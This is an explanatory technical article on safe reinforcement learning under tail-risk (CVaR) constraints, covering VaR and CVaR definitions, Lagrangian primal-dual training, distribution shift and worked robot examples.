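# Keeping tail risk low when the data shift: CVaR-constrained reinforcement learning and adaptive primal-dual control

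## Tail risk, constraints and distribution shift

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The system acts, its surroundings respond, and it receives a numerical reward. Training changes the system's behaviour to increase the total reward. Safe reinforcement learning also counts damage or broken rules, and looks for behaviour that earns a high reward while keeping that count within a limit. Most methods limit the average count, which can stay low even when a small share of runs goes very badly. The harm in those runs is the tail risk.

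Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) measures tail risk as the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. It comes from finance and insurance. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) gave a practical way to compute and minimise it for investment portfolios, and reinforcement learning researchers later used it to limit learned behaviour. Any such limit depends on losses measured under particular conditions. Distribution shift is a difference between those conditions and the ones the system meets later, and it can make the bad cases more common.

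### Policies, episodes and costs

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that a system uses to choose an action in each situation. An episode is one complete run of a task. At each step, the policy picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the system receives a reward for progress and a cost for undesirable behaviour. The episode cost is the sum of the costs over the run.

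Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use simulated robots from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark suite, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. In the navigation tasks, each step's cost is the number of safety violations at that moment. In the locomotion tasks, the cost is 1 if the robot exceeds a speed threshold and 0 otherwise. The cost limit is 25 for the whole episode.

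A Markov decision process, the usual model of step-by-step decisions, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of reaching each next state after each action, and a reward. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost and a limit d. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most d. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes a CMDP more briefly as having several reward functions, one of which sets the objective while the others restrict what policies can do.

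The starting state, the environment's responses and often the policy's choice of actions are random. Running one policy a hundred times therefore produces a range of episode costs, and the standard CMDP constraint limits only their mean. Tetteh and Fleming give a simple example. Suppose 90 episodes out of 100 have zero cost and the other 10 have a cost of 100 each. The mean is 10, so the policy satisfies a limit of 25 even though one episode in ten has a cost four times that limit.

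### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

The tail fraction α is the share of episodes counted as the worst cases; α = 0.1 means the worst 10%. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the cost at which that worst share begins. Formally, it is the smallest number z such that at least a share 1 − α of episodes have a cost of z or less. CVaR is the average cost within the worst share.

In the example, the ten worst episodes all cost 100, so CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100 and the policy fails the limit of 25. The VaR, however, is 0, because 90 per cent of episodes cost 0 or less. Any threshold from 0 up to 100 would separate the good episodes from the bad ones, and the VaR is by convention the lowest of these.

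VaR can be 0 for a policy that fails badly one time in ten, so it seems a poor measure of danger. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explains that VaR is a quantile and so does not depend on how the costs are spread beyond it. If each failure costs 10,000, the VaR is still 0, while the CVaR is 10,000.

VaR also lacks subadditivity, which requires the combined risk of two things to be no more than the sum of their separate risks. For example, two independent copies of the example system each have a VaR of 0, but the chance that at least one has a bad episode is 19%, so the VaR of their total cost is 100. CVaR meets the requirement in this case, since the CVaR of the total is 110, well below the 200 from adding the two separate CVaRs.

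In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) recommend VaR when failure is a definite event, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. A limit on VaR then amounts to a limit on the probability of failure, and measuring how bad each failure was may add little.

Many texts describe CVaR as the average of all costs at or above the VaR. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) add the condition that there is no probability mass exactly at the VaR. The example violates this condition because 90% of the episodes have a cost of 0, which is the VaR. Averaging all costs at or above 0 therefore includes all hundred episodes and gives the ordinary mean, 10.

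Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, pointed out that the competing definitions of a tail average agree for continuous losses but can differ when the distribution has jumps. Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed no jumps in their first paper for simplicity, then extended their work to distributions with jumps in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002). The later paper notes that such distributions are important in practice because finite samples and scenario models produce them. Any batch of recorded episodes is a finite sample. With 100 episodes and α = 0.1, Tetteh and Fleming sort the costs and average the ten highest, which avoids the disagreement between definitions.

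### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Sorting works for measuring a finished policy. For training one, it helps to write CVaR as the answer to a small minimisation problem:

CVaR(Z) = minimum over ν of { ν + E[(Z − ν)⁺] / α }

Here Z is the episode cost, E is the expected value, and ν is a trial threshold. The term (Z − ν)⁺ is the amount by which the cost exceeds the threshold, or zero if it does not.

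Raising ν slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by that amount times the share of episodes whose cost exceeds ν, divided by α. The total therefore falls while more than a share α of episodes have costs above ν, and rises once fewer do, so the minimum is at the VaR. Its value there is the VaR plus the average excess over it in the worst α share of episodes, which equals the average cost of those episodes.

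The 90/10 example is easy to check by hand:

- At ν = 0 the average excess is the mean cost, 10. Dividing by 0.1 gives 100, and the total is 0 + 100 = 100.
- At ν = 100 no episode exceeds the threshold, so the total is 100 + 0 = 100.

Every value in between also gives 100, because exactly 10% of the episodes lie above it. This is the flat case in Rockafellar and Uryasev's theorem, in which the best values of ν form an interval and the VaR is its left end, here 0. The total is higher outside the interval. For example, ν = 150 gives 150.

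The formula gives CVaR without requiring the VaR first. For every ν, the expression is at least as large as the true CVaR, so a policy meets the CVaR limit if some ν brings the expression to d or below. An algorithm can therefore search for the policy and ν together. Replacing the expected value with an average over recorded episodes makes the expression a convex, piecewise linear function of ν, which is easy to minimise. Optimising the policy is harder, because Rockafellar and Uryasev's guarantee for the joint search requires a loss that is convex in the decision, and the cost of a neural network policy is generally not convex in the network's weights.

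Whether a policy meets the constraint depends heavily on α. Chow, Tamar and colleagues note that CVaR equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the largest possible cost as α shrinks towards zero. In the example, CVaR is 10 at α = 1, exactly 25 at α = 0.4, 50 at α = 0.2, and 100 at α = 0.1 or below, so the policy passes at 0.4 but fails at 0.3 on the same hundred episodes. Chow, Tamar and colleagues also show that CVaR equals a worst-case mean under limited changes to the probabilities, which links it to robustness.

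### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

Training algorithms are good at maximising one number. A constrained problem has a number to maximise and a condition to meet, and the standard device for merging them is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Here π is the policy, J_r its expected total reward and J_c its expected total cost. The Lagrange multiplier λ is the penalty for each unit of cost above the limit. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form of the problem, which is to find the policy that maximizes L and the λ that minimizes that maximum. In practice λ rises while the cost is over the limit and falls, but never below zero, while the cost is under it. A primal-dual method alternates or combines updates to the policy, which is the primal part, and to the multiplier, which is the dual part.

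For any fixed λ, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of r − λc at each step, where r is the original reward and c is the cost. The approach is popular largely because existing algorithms can run on this adjusted reward with little change. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), a high λ at the optimum means that the system gives up a lot of reward to reduce the cost.

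When cost is measured by its mean, the 90/10 policy has a violation of 10 − 25 = −15. The constraint is slack, so λ gradually falls to zero and stops affecting training. More generally, Tetteh and Fleming point out that two policies with the same mean cost produce the same violation, however different their tails. Replacing J_c with CVaR makes the violation 100 − 25 = 75, which raises λ. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues build their Lagrangian this way, using the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression for CVaR, and update the policy, ν and λ together.

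The Lagrangian's reliability depends on the policies available. For any λ, the largest attainable L is at least as high as the best reward obtainable under the constraint. The difference between the lowest such bound and that best reward is the duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the gap is zero for constraints on expected totals under Slater's condition, which requires that some policy satisfy every limit by some margin. This result supports the formulation, but it is less reassuring about any particular training run, because Tetteh and Fleming caution that with neural networks the Lagrangian does not guarantee that the trained policy meets even the mean constraint.

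### Three kinds of shift

So far, we have assumed that the hundred episodes are representative of all future episodes. That assumption fails under a distribution shift, but the term doesn't specify what has changed. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) found that some definitions compare whole trajectories, some compare how often a policy visits each state, and some compare datasets. They propose naming the component that changed: the starting states, how the system observes its surroundings, how the chosen actions are carried out, the dynamics or the reward. They also propose saying when it changed, since a change can happen between training and deployment, during operation, or both.

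The simplest kind of shift is a change in the inputs. For example, a delivery robot trained mostly in empty corridors starts work in a crowded hospital, or dirt on the lens alters its camera images. Each action has the same physical effect as before, but difficult situations come up more often or look unfamiliar.

When the dynamics change, the same action has different consequences. On a wet floor, for example, a robot needs more distance to stop from the same speed with the same braking command. A policy may therefore choose badly even if every state it encounters also appeared in training, because it was trained when braking was more effective.

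Some changes in the data come from the system's own actions. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the examples of traffic forecasts, which influence the traffic they predict, and a bank's default-risk model, which does not match the outcomes that follow once the bank acts on it. The common response is to retrain on fresh data, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that deploying the retrained model changes the data again, so the problem soon returns. A more routine effect of learning is that an updated policy visits new states while the environment works as before, which Wibowo and colleagues do not automatically count as a shift in the environment.

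These distinctions matter when judging claims of robustness. In the benchmarks and experiments that Wibowo and colleagues examined, no single method did best under every kind of change, and success under one kind did not guarantee success under another. Using operating data alone to identify which component has changed remains an open problem.

A tail limit is also more sensitive to shift than a mean limit. Suppose that further training cuts the bad episodes in the example from ten in a hundred to two, each still with a cost of 100. The mean is now 2 and the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 20, so the policy meets both limits. If conditions then change and the bad episodes double to four in a hundred, the mean rises from 2 to 4, which an operator could easily take for noise, but the CVaR rises from 20 to 40 and exceeds its limit.

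Some methods train policies under a limit on CVaR, usually with a Lagrange multiplier that sets the weight on violations. Others keep adjusting a multiplier or a threshold while the system runs, based on measured violations or losses.

### Notation

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z | episode cost |
| α | tail fraction: the share of worst cases in the average |
| ν | trial threshold in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula; the VaR is a minimising value |
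| d | limit: the highest mean cost or CVaR that the constraint allows |
| λ | Lagrange multiplier: the weight on constraint violation |
| u | control setting: the single number an online controller adjusts, such as a filter threshold |

The same letters have different meanings in the original papers. Rockafellar and Uryasev write β for the confidence level, so β = 0.9 refers to the worst 10%, and α for the threshold ν. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues write α for the confidence level and β for the cost limit. *SHAPO* (2026), a paper on safe exploration, also uses β for the limit, but *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) uses it for the tail fraction. Some papers on online control write λ for the setting u, rather than for a Lagrange multiplier.

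Chow, Tamar and colleagues call α a confidence level but use it as a tail fraction in their CVaR formula, so the name alone can mislead. The safest check is whether the formula divides by the symbol itself, which makes it the tail fraction, or by one minus the symbol, which makes it the confidence level.

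## Deciding what the tail limit applies to

A limit such as "CVaR at most 25 at α = 0.1" does not specify which cost it applies to. It could be the total cost of an episode, the cost at a single step, or the cost still to come from the system's current state. A designer also has to decide whether CVaR is the right measure. Both decisions come before training and affect how hard the training problem is.

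### Whole episodes, single steps or the future from each state

A limit on an episode's total cost suits harm that adds up, such as wear on a joint or money lost. It ignores how the cost is spread within the episode, so a hundred small scrapes can count the same as one crash.

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* applies CVaR to single steps instead. The tail is the worst α share of all steps pooled across episodes, where each situation appears as often as the policy visits it. This suits harm that depends on a single moment, and the paper's locomotion experiments use it to limit a robot's speed.

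The two versions can disagree completely. Take 100 episodes of ten steps each, with α = 0.1:

- Policy A has one step with a cost of 20 in every episode, and no other costs. Every total is 20, so the CVaR of the total is 20. One step in ten costs 20, so the CVaR of the step cost is also 20.
- Policy B has no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 10 at every step of the other ten. The CVaR of the total is 100, but the CVaR of the step cost is only 10.

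A meets a limit of 25 on the total but fails a limit of 15 on the step cost, and B does the opposite.

A tight enough step limit guarantees that the episode limit is met. The worst tenth of the episodes contains a tenth of all the steps, so the average step cost in those episodes cannot exceed the step CVaR. Keeping the step CVaR at or below 2.5 therefore keeps the CVaR of the ten-step total at or below 25. This limit is so strict, however, that it rules out policy A even though A's total never exceeds 20.

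Timing matters too when later costs are discounted, meaning each step counts for slightly less than the one before. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 100 at step 500 adds only about 0.66 to the discounted total. In the pool of steps, it is still a cost of 100 but has a very small weight, so the CVaR over steps will reflect it if α is small enough.

A third option is to limit the predicted future cost from every state the policy can reach. Suppose the robot enters a narrow passage in 2 of every 100 episodes and incurs a cost of 100 there, while the other 98 episodes have no cost. The CVaR of the total is 20, which is within the limit, but the predicted cost at the entrance to the passage is 100, which exceeds it. The per-state limit therefore protects people in the passage no matter how rarely the robot goes there. If every action inside the passage leads to the same cost, the robot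 can meet the limit only by staying out.

The per-state version ignores costs already incurred. A robot that has incurred a cost of 24 and will incur 20 more meets a limit of 25 from its current state, but finishes with 44. Applying the limit at the start of the episode catches such runs only if they are common enough to raise the CVaR there. The per-state version also requires reliable predictions for states the policy has rarely visited.

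### Mean, chance constraint, CVaR or every episode

There are four common ways to limit the chosen quantity. Two are to limit its mean or its CVaR. A third, the chance constraint, limits the probability that the cost exceeds d. The fourth, the almost-sure constraint, requires the cost to stay within d with probability one, which in practice means in every episode. The table compares all four for four policies, using d = 25, α = 0.1 and, for the chance constraint, a 10% allowed probability of exceeding d.

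| Costs in 100 episodes | Mean | Share above 25 | CVaR | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 at 0, 20 at 30 | 6 (pass) | 20% (fail) | 30 (fail) | 30 (fail) |
| 90 at 0, 10 at 100 | 10 (pass) | 10% (pass) | 100 (fail) | 100 (fail) |
| 98 at 0, 2 at 100 | 2 (pass) | 2% (pass) | 20 (pass) | 100 (fail) |
| 100 at 24 | 24 (pass) | 0% (pass) | 24 (pass) | 24 (pass) |

The mean can stay low despite a bad tail, as the earlier 90/10 example showed. A chance constraint, like VaR, doesn't measure how far a bad episode exceeds the limit. CVaR depends only on the tail, and because it is an average, it can stay low despite a very rare disaster. The almost-sure constraint treats all costs below the limit the same, so it allows the policy whose cost is always 24, which does twelve times as much total harm as the one with two bad episodes.

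In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) argue for almost-sure constraints in applications such as aircraft landing and take-off. Their method adds safety information to the state and reshapes the objective, so that any reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the policy. They report that it can outperform other leading methods when meeting the constraint is very important. The drawback of an almost-sure limit is that one failure in a million counts the same as one in ten. If a gust of wind can always cause some failure, no policy satisfies the limit. Even when a policy does satisfy it, no finite number of episodes without a failure can prove this.

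A smaller α makes the CVaR limit stricter. At α = 0.02, for example, the policy with two bad episodes has a CVaR of 100 and fails. But a smaller α also requires more data. Out of 1,000 recorded episodes, 100 fall in the tail at α = 0.1, but only 10 at α = 0.01. One more episode with a cost of 100 can raise the measured CVaR by 10 points at α = 0.01, compared with 1 point at α = 0.1. Keeping 100 tail episodes at α = 0.01 takes 10,000 episodes.

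### Why the tail of a total does not split into steps

When the goal is to optimize an expected total, the best action depends only on the current state. An algorithm can therefore work backwards from the end, solving a small problem at each step. Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on this method, called dynamic programming. It doesn't work for the CVaR of a total, because the best action can also depend on what happened earlier.

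Suppose a robot makes a two-part trip. The first part has no cost in 95 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 30 in the other five. The robot then reaches a junction and has two options. The detour always costs 12. The shortcut costs 30 one time in five and nothing otherwise, for an average of 6. There are four possible plans:

| After no cost | After a cost of 30 | CVaR of the total at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
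| detour | detour | 27 |
| shortcut | shortcut | 33 |
| shortcut | detour | 36 |
| detour | shortcut | 24 |

Only the last plan meets a limit of 25. Its ten worst episodes are one at 60, four at 30 and five at 12, which average 24. A policy whose only input is the junction cannot follow this plan, because the junction looks the same in both cases. Choosing at random doesn't help either, since the CVaR of a mixture is never lower than the weighted average of the CVaRs of the plans being mixed.

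The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula explains the pattern. For this plan the best threshold ν is 12, and only cost above 12 counts towards the tail. If the first part has no cost, the detour brings the total to 12 and adds nothing to the excess, whereas the shortcut sometimes takes the total 18 above the threshold. If the first part has a cost of 30, the total is already over the threshold and every further unit of cost counts in full, so the robot should take the shortcut, which has the lower average cost.

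Now suppose the robot recalculates at the junction, applying CVaR at α = 0.1 to the remaining cost alone. The detour scores 12 and the shortcut 30, so it always takes the detour and ends up with an overall CVaR of 27. This is an example of time inconsistency, in which the plan that was best at the start no longer looks best partway through, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, cite it as one reason CVaR is hard to optimise, and note that the best policy may also depend on history, which is another.

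Some methods apply the risk measure separately at each step, which gives a nested risk measure. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that nesting restores the step-by-step structure but may not measure the tail of the total, and often makes behaviour too conservative. In the example, the nested calculation gives the successful plan a score of 36 instead of 24, because it assigns the shortcut a cost of 30 whenever the first part went badly.

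The step-cost version from *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* also avoids the problem. Once its threshold is fixed, each step's contribution depends only on that step, so a standard algorithm can solve it. But as policies A and B showed, limiting the tail of step costs is different from limiting the tail of the total cost.

### Adding the accumulated cost to the state

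Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that dynamic programming can work for the CVaR of a total if the state includes the accumulated cost. Rewritten for costs, their method has four steps:

1. Choose a trial threshold ν and treat it as a budget.
2. Subtract each cost from the budget as the run proceeds, and include the remaining budget in the state.
3. Find the policy with the lowest expected overspend at the end of the run.
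4. Add ν to that overspend divided by α, and search for the ν that gives the lowest result.

In the example, with a budget of 12, the robot reaches the junction with either 12 left or an overspend of 18. These are now separate states, so the policy can choose the detour in one and the shortcut in the other. The expected overspend is 1.2, which gives a result of 12 + 1.2/0.1 = 24. The best result is 75 with a budget of 0 and 33 with a budget of 30, both higher than 24, so the search settles on 12.

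The third step works because expected overspend is an ordinary average. With discounting, the method also divides the remaining budget by the discount factor at each step to keep it on the same scale as the next cost.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. Even if the robot has only a few dozen possible positions, the budget can take any value, and an algorithm must compute an answer for every combination of position and budget. Several researchers therefore looked for an extra variable with a smaller range.

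### Adding the tail fraction instead

In 2015, Chow, Tamar and colleagues proposed adding the current tail fraction to the state. It always lies between 0 and 1, so a grid of values can cover it. They built on a theorem by Pflug and Pichler about a fixed policy:

CVaR at α of Z = maximum over ξ of Σ P(s′) ξ(s′) × [CVaR at αξ(s′) of Z, given s′]

Here s′ is the next state and P(s′) is its probability. The weights ξ(s′) lie between 0 and 1/α and average 1. They determine how much of the overall tail comes from each next state, and the theorem uses the weights that give the highest cost.

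For example, with 20 episodes and α = 0.5, the tail is the worst ten. Ten episodes start in room B, where five cost 30 and five cost 10. The other ten start in room A, where the robot chooses between a steady action that always costs 20 and a gamble that costs 40 in two episodes and 0 in eight. With the steady action, the worst ten episodes are five from each room, for a CVaR of 25. With the gamble, they are two from A and eight from B, for a CVaR of 26. The theorem gives both figures correctly, and the steady action is better by this measure.

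To find the best policy, Chow, Tamar and colleagues changed the order of the calculation. Their method first picks the best action for each state and tail fraction, and only then looks for the worst split. In the example, that gives:

| Tail episodes from A | Average with steady action | Average with gamble | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 26 | 22 |
| 3 | 23 | 25 | 23 |
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
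| 5 | 25 | 23 | 23 |

The highest figure in the last column is 24, so the method gives a CVaR of 24, which no policy achieves. The two actions also tie at that split, so the method may return the gamble, which is the worse choice. If the limit were 24, the method would wrongly indicate that the robot can meet it.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues claimed that their method found the best policy for every tail fraction at once. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proved that this is false in general. It traced the error to the change of order and gave a counterexample with only a single decision. A finer grid doesn't help, because rounding doesn't cause the error. The paper also lists several later algorithms that inherited the problem, as well as an application to vehicle motion planning.

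Their proof affects neither the formula for a fixed policy nor methods that add the accumulated cost or reward to the state. The 2015 paper's result linking CVaR to robustness is also separate from the faulty step.

Godbout and Durand explained that the method's figure is accurate only if the tail fractions it assigns to later states match the worst episodes of the policy it returns. In the example, the figure is based on four tail episodes from room A, but the steady action produces five and the gamble two. They also constructed a problem in which no single policy based on the state and current tail fraction is best for every starting α. They advise training a policy for the particular α that matters.

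### Spreading the tail signal over the run

After these results, adding the accumulated cost looked like the sounder approach, but it also has practical problems. In Bäuerle and Ott's formulation, the learning signal comes only at the end of the run, so, as Muni and colleagues point out, it effectively never comes in a run without an end. The calculation is also guaranteed to converge to the right answer only from a restricted set of starting guesses. Among bounded functions, the usual setting for such algorithms, its only stable solution is zero everywhere, which contains no information about risk.

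Their solution is to charge any increase in overspend as soon as it happens, and to give credit when a later gain reduces it. In the junction example with a budget of 12, a cost of 30 in the first part immediately produces a charge of 18. If the shortcut then costs another 30, the second charge is 30. The two charges add up to 48, which equals the final overspend, so the best policy doesn't change.

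In the paper's notation, z is the running total of rewards plus the starting budget, and the new reward at each step is min(0, z + r) − min(0, z). The paper's worked example uses rewards of +1, −3 and +1, a discount factor of 0.5 and a starting budget of 0. The original method gives a signal of 0 at all three steps, while the new one gives 0, −1 and +1. The discounted sum of the new signals is −0.25, which equals the discounted return of the run.

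Muni and colleagues prove that repeated updates with the new rule converge to the correct value from any bounded starting guess. They also show that the budget can be restricted to a finite range without losing the best policy. With non-positive rewards, rounding the budget down to a grid gives a lower bound on the best achievable CVaR, and rounding up gives an upper bound. Each bound is off by at most γΔ / ((1 − γ)α), where γ is the discount factor and Δ is the grid spacing. A smaller α therefore needs a finer grid to keep the same error bound, as well as more data.

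They tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a four-by-five grid. Each step used one unit of fuel, craters carried a penalty of 10, and the robot moved in an unintended direction a quarter of the time. One algorithm was given the probabilities of each move, and the other, a form of Q-learning, learned from experience. Because the budget can be calculated from the reward with simple arithmetic, Q-learning could use each step to update its estimates for every budget level at once. A single training run therefore covered all values of α, with a different starting budget for each. Godbout and Durand's objection doesn't apply here, because it concerns policies that track the tail fraction.

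The researchers ran both algorithms with ten random seeds and 5,000 budget levels, then recorded 10,000 runs of each policy. As α fell, the robot entered fewer craters and the worst returns improved. At small α, both algorithms achieved a better CVaR than a policy trained for average return. Their results were close except at α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the robot began to take a longer, safer route and the Q-learning results varied more.

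In the experiments, the gap between the upper and lower bounds shrank towards zero as the grid became finer, but the guarantee is looser. With the experiment's grid and a discount factor of 0.9, the formula allows an error of about 4 at α = 0.1 and about 40 at α = 0.01, for returns that can range from −100 to 0.

Muni and colleagues compared their algorithms with each other and with the average-based policy, so the experiment doesn't show how much faster these algorithms learn than one that uses Bäuerle and Ott's original signal. They tested only problems small enough for a table to hold every state, and left neural networks to future work. Their method also maximises the CVaR of a single return that combines fuel use and crater penalties, rather than enforcing a separate limit d on the cost.

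## Training a policy under a CVaR constraint with a Lagrange multiplier

The task is to find the policy with the highest average reward among those whose CVaR stays within a separate limit d. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow and colleagues give an algorithm for this problem that needs only sampled episodes.

Borkar and Jain had already studied a CVaR constraint on decisions over a fixed number of steps. In *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014) describe Borkar and Jain's solution as a sketch of a stochastic approximation algorithm, which makes many small corrections based on noisy measurements. In *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs*, which first appeared in 2014, Prashanth (2018) adds that Borkar and Jain relied on a strong assumption about the cost function, known as separability.

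Chow and Ghavamzadeh's algorithm had the same three updates as the later one, but it minimised the average of a cost and limited the CVaR of that same cost. The later paper allows two costs, so a robot can, for example, minimise its travel time while keeping the CVaR of damage within a limit.

### One round of training

Each round starts with a batch of episodes, all run with the current policy. The algorithm records the total reward R and the total cost Z of each episode, then makes three updates. They appear here in this reference's notation, with a reward to maximise where the paper has a cost to minimise:

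- Threshold: ν ← ν − s₁ λ (1 − q/α)
- Policy: θ ← θ + s₂ × average of g (R − λ(Z − ν)⁺/α)
- Multiplier: λ ← λ + s₃ (ν + average of (Z − ν)⁺/α − d)

The symbols s₁, s₂ and s₃ are step sizes, and θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network.

In the threshold update, q is the share of episodes in the batch whose cost is at least ν. When q is larger than α, too many episodes count as tail episodes and ν rises, and when q is smaller, ν falls. The size of the update also depends on λ, so ν stays constant while λ is zero.

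In the policy update, g is the direction in which moving θ makes that episode's actions more likely. The bracketed term is the episode's score, which is its reward minus a penalty for cost above ν. The update raises the probability of an episode's actions more when the score is higher, and lowers it when the score is negative. For example, suppose every episode earns a reward of 50, with λ = 0.5, ν = 50 and α = 0.1. An episode with no cost scores 50. An episode with a cost of 100 exceeds the threshold by 50, so its penalty is 0.5 × 50/0.1 = 250 and its score is −200.

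The algorithm can calculate g without knowing the environment's transition probabilities. The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's action probabilities and these transition probabilities. Only the action probabilities depend on θ, so the transition terms in the logarithm of this product have zero gradient.

The bracketed term in the multiplier update is the Rockafellar–Uryasev estimate of CVaR minus its limit. The algorithm keeps λ between zero and a preset ceiling. If λ settles at the ceiling, the algorithm doubles the ceiling and continues training.

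### The updates on the 90/10 example

Suppose the 90/10 policy from the earlier example is trained with a limit of d = 25, α = 0.1 and a multiplier step size of 0.01. With a correct ν, the CVaR estimate is 75 above the limit, so λ rises by 0.75. The mean cost is 15 below the limit, so a multiplier based on the mean would fall by 0.15, or stay at zero if it was already there.

An incorrect ν can make the estimate too high but never too low, so the error makes training too cautious. At ν = 150, for example, the estimate is 150, and λ rises by 1.25 instead of 0.75. The threshold update corrects the error because no episode has a cost as high as 150, so q is zero and ν falls.

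The policy update has a more serious weakness when many episodes share the same high cost. Suppose 20 episodes out of 100 cost 100 and the rest cost nothing. The threshold ν then settles around 100, where the excess is close to zero in every episode. The policy gets almost no penalty even though the CVaR is 100 and λ keeps rising. This happens because cutting the bad episodes from 20 to 19 leaves the worst ten unchanged, so the CVaR stays the same. If the bad episodes had a range of costs, some would lie above ν and the update would penalize them.

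Prashanth's version updates after every episode rather than after a batch, so the multiplier would be very erratic if it used each episode's CVaR estimate directly. At ν = 50 in the 90/10 example, an episode with no cost gives an estimate of 50, while a bad one gives 50 + 50/0.1 = 550. The estimates average 100 over many episodes, but single multiplier steps would be 0.25 or 5.25. Prashanth therefore updates λ using a running average of the estimates. This version's threshold update also leaves out λ, so ν keeps tracking the VaR when the multiplier is zero. A second variant uses batches, and the paper gives convergence proofs for both but no experiments.

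### Why the updates run at different speeds

The three quantities depend on each other. The correct ν depends on the policy's costs, the best policy depends on λ, and the correct λ depends on the CVaR of the policy that results. If all three changed at similar speeds, each would be adjusting to values of the others that were still changing.

Chow and colleagues use step sizes that shrink at different rates, so that ν moves fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest. One schedule that meets their conditions uses a step of 1/k^0.6 for ν, 1/k^0.8 for the policy and 1/k for λ, where k is the round number. All three steps start at 1. By round 10,000 they are about 0.004, 0.0006 and 0.0001, so the step for ν is about 40 times the step for λ.

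The conditions also require each series of step sizes to sum to infinity and the squares of those step sizes to have a finite sum. The infinite sum lets a parameter move as far as necessary, and the finite sum of squares makes the random errors from sampling die out.

This separation simplifies the proof. The policy and λ barely change while the threshold ν adjusts, so ν settles at the VaR of the current policy. The policy improves as if ν were always correct and λ were fixed. λ changes as if ν and the policy had already settled for its current value.

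### What the convergence theorem covers

By the theorem, training converges with probability one to a locally optimal policy. Such a policy meets the CVaR limit, and no small change to θ would increase the reward without breaking the limit. A very different policy may still be better. Prashanth notes that finding the best policy overall is intractable even when the risk measure is variance, which is simpler to handle than CVaR.

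At convergence, either the CVaR equals the limit or λ is zero, because a positive λ would keep falling while the CVaR was below the limit.

The theorem assumes that some policy meets the limit with a margin. Otherwise the violation never goes away, and λ keeps rising as the algorithm doubles the ceiling on λ. The theorem also assumes that the action probabilities change smoothly with θ and that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. Finally, the algorithm must draw all its episodes from one environment, whose transition probabilities and costs stay the same in every round.

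Another limitation is that the batch algorithm can train a policy that takes only the current state as input. Such a policy cannot carry out the best plan in the junction example, because that plan depends on the cost already incurred. "Locally optimal" then means optimal only among policies that cannot carry out that plan.

### Why shrinking steps miss a later shift

The shrinking steps that make the method converge also make it slow to respond to later changes. In the earlier example of a shift, the bad episodes doubled and the CVaR rose from 20 to 40, which is 15 above the limit.

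Suppose λ has to rise by 1 to bring the policy back within the limit, and that the violation stays at 15 in the meantime. With a constant step size of 0.01, λ rises by 0.15 per round and gets there in 7 rounds. With steps of 1/k, the delay depends on when the change happens:

| Change comes after | First step of λ | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds | about 0.15 | 7 |
| 10,000 rounds | about 0.0015 | about 690 |
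| 1,000,000 rounds | about 0.000015 | about 69,000 |

The delay grows in proportion to the length of training before the change. At 100 episodes per round, 69,000 rounds require 6.9 million episodes under the new conditions. The policy's steps have also shrunk by then. A constant step size would react faster, but it violates the condition that the squared step sizes have a finite sum, so λ would keep fluctuating with the sampling noise instead of settling.

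In ordinary use, the algorithm converges, returns a policy and stops. The multiplier affects the policy only during training. If the robot later encounters a wet floor, the method doesn't measure the new violations or respond to them.

### Learning before the episode ends

Gradient estimates based on whole episodes vary a lot from batch to batch, especially when the episodes are long. Chow and colleagues therefore also give actor-critic algorithms, which update the policy after every step and use a second learned function, the critic, to predict future cost.

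These algorithms add the remaining budget to the state, as in Bäuerle and Ott's method, with ν as the starting budget. At the end of the episode, they apply a penalty of λ/α per unit of overspend. These changes turn the Lagrangian for a fixed λ and ν into an ordinary decision problem and give the policy the information it needed at the junction.

The critic has to learn faster than everything else, which makes four learning speeds in total. One version updates ν by comparing the critic's predictions for two starting budgets, one slightly above ν and one slightly below. Another version updates ν at the end of the episode, based on whether the budget ran out.

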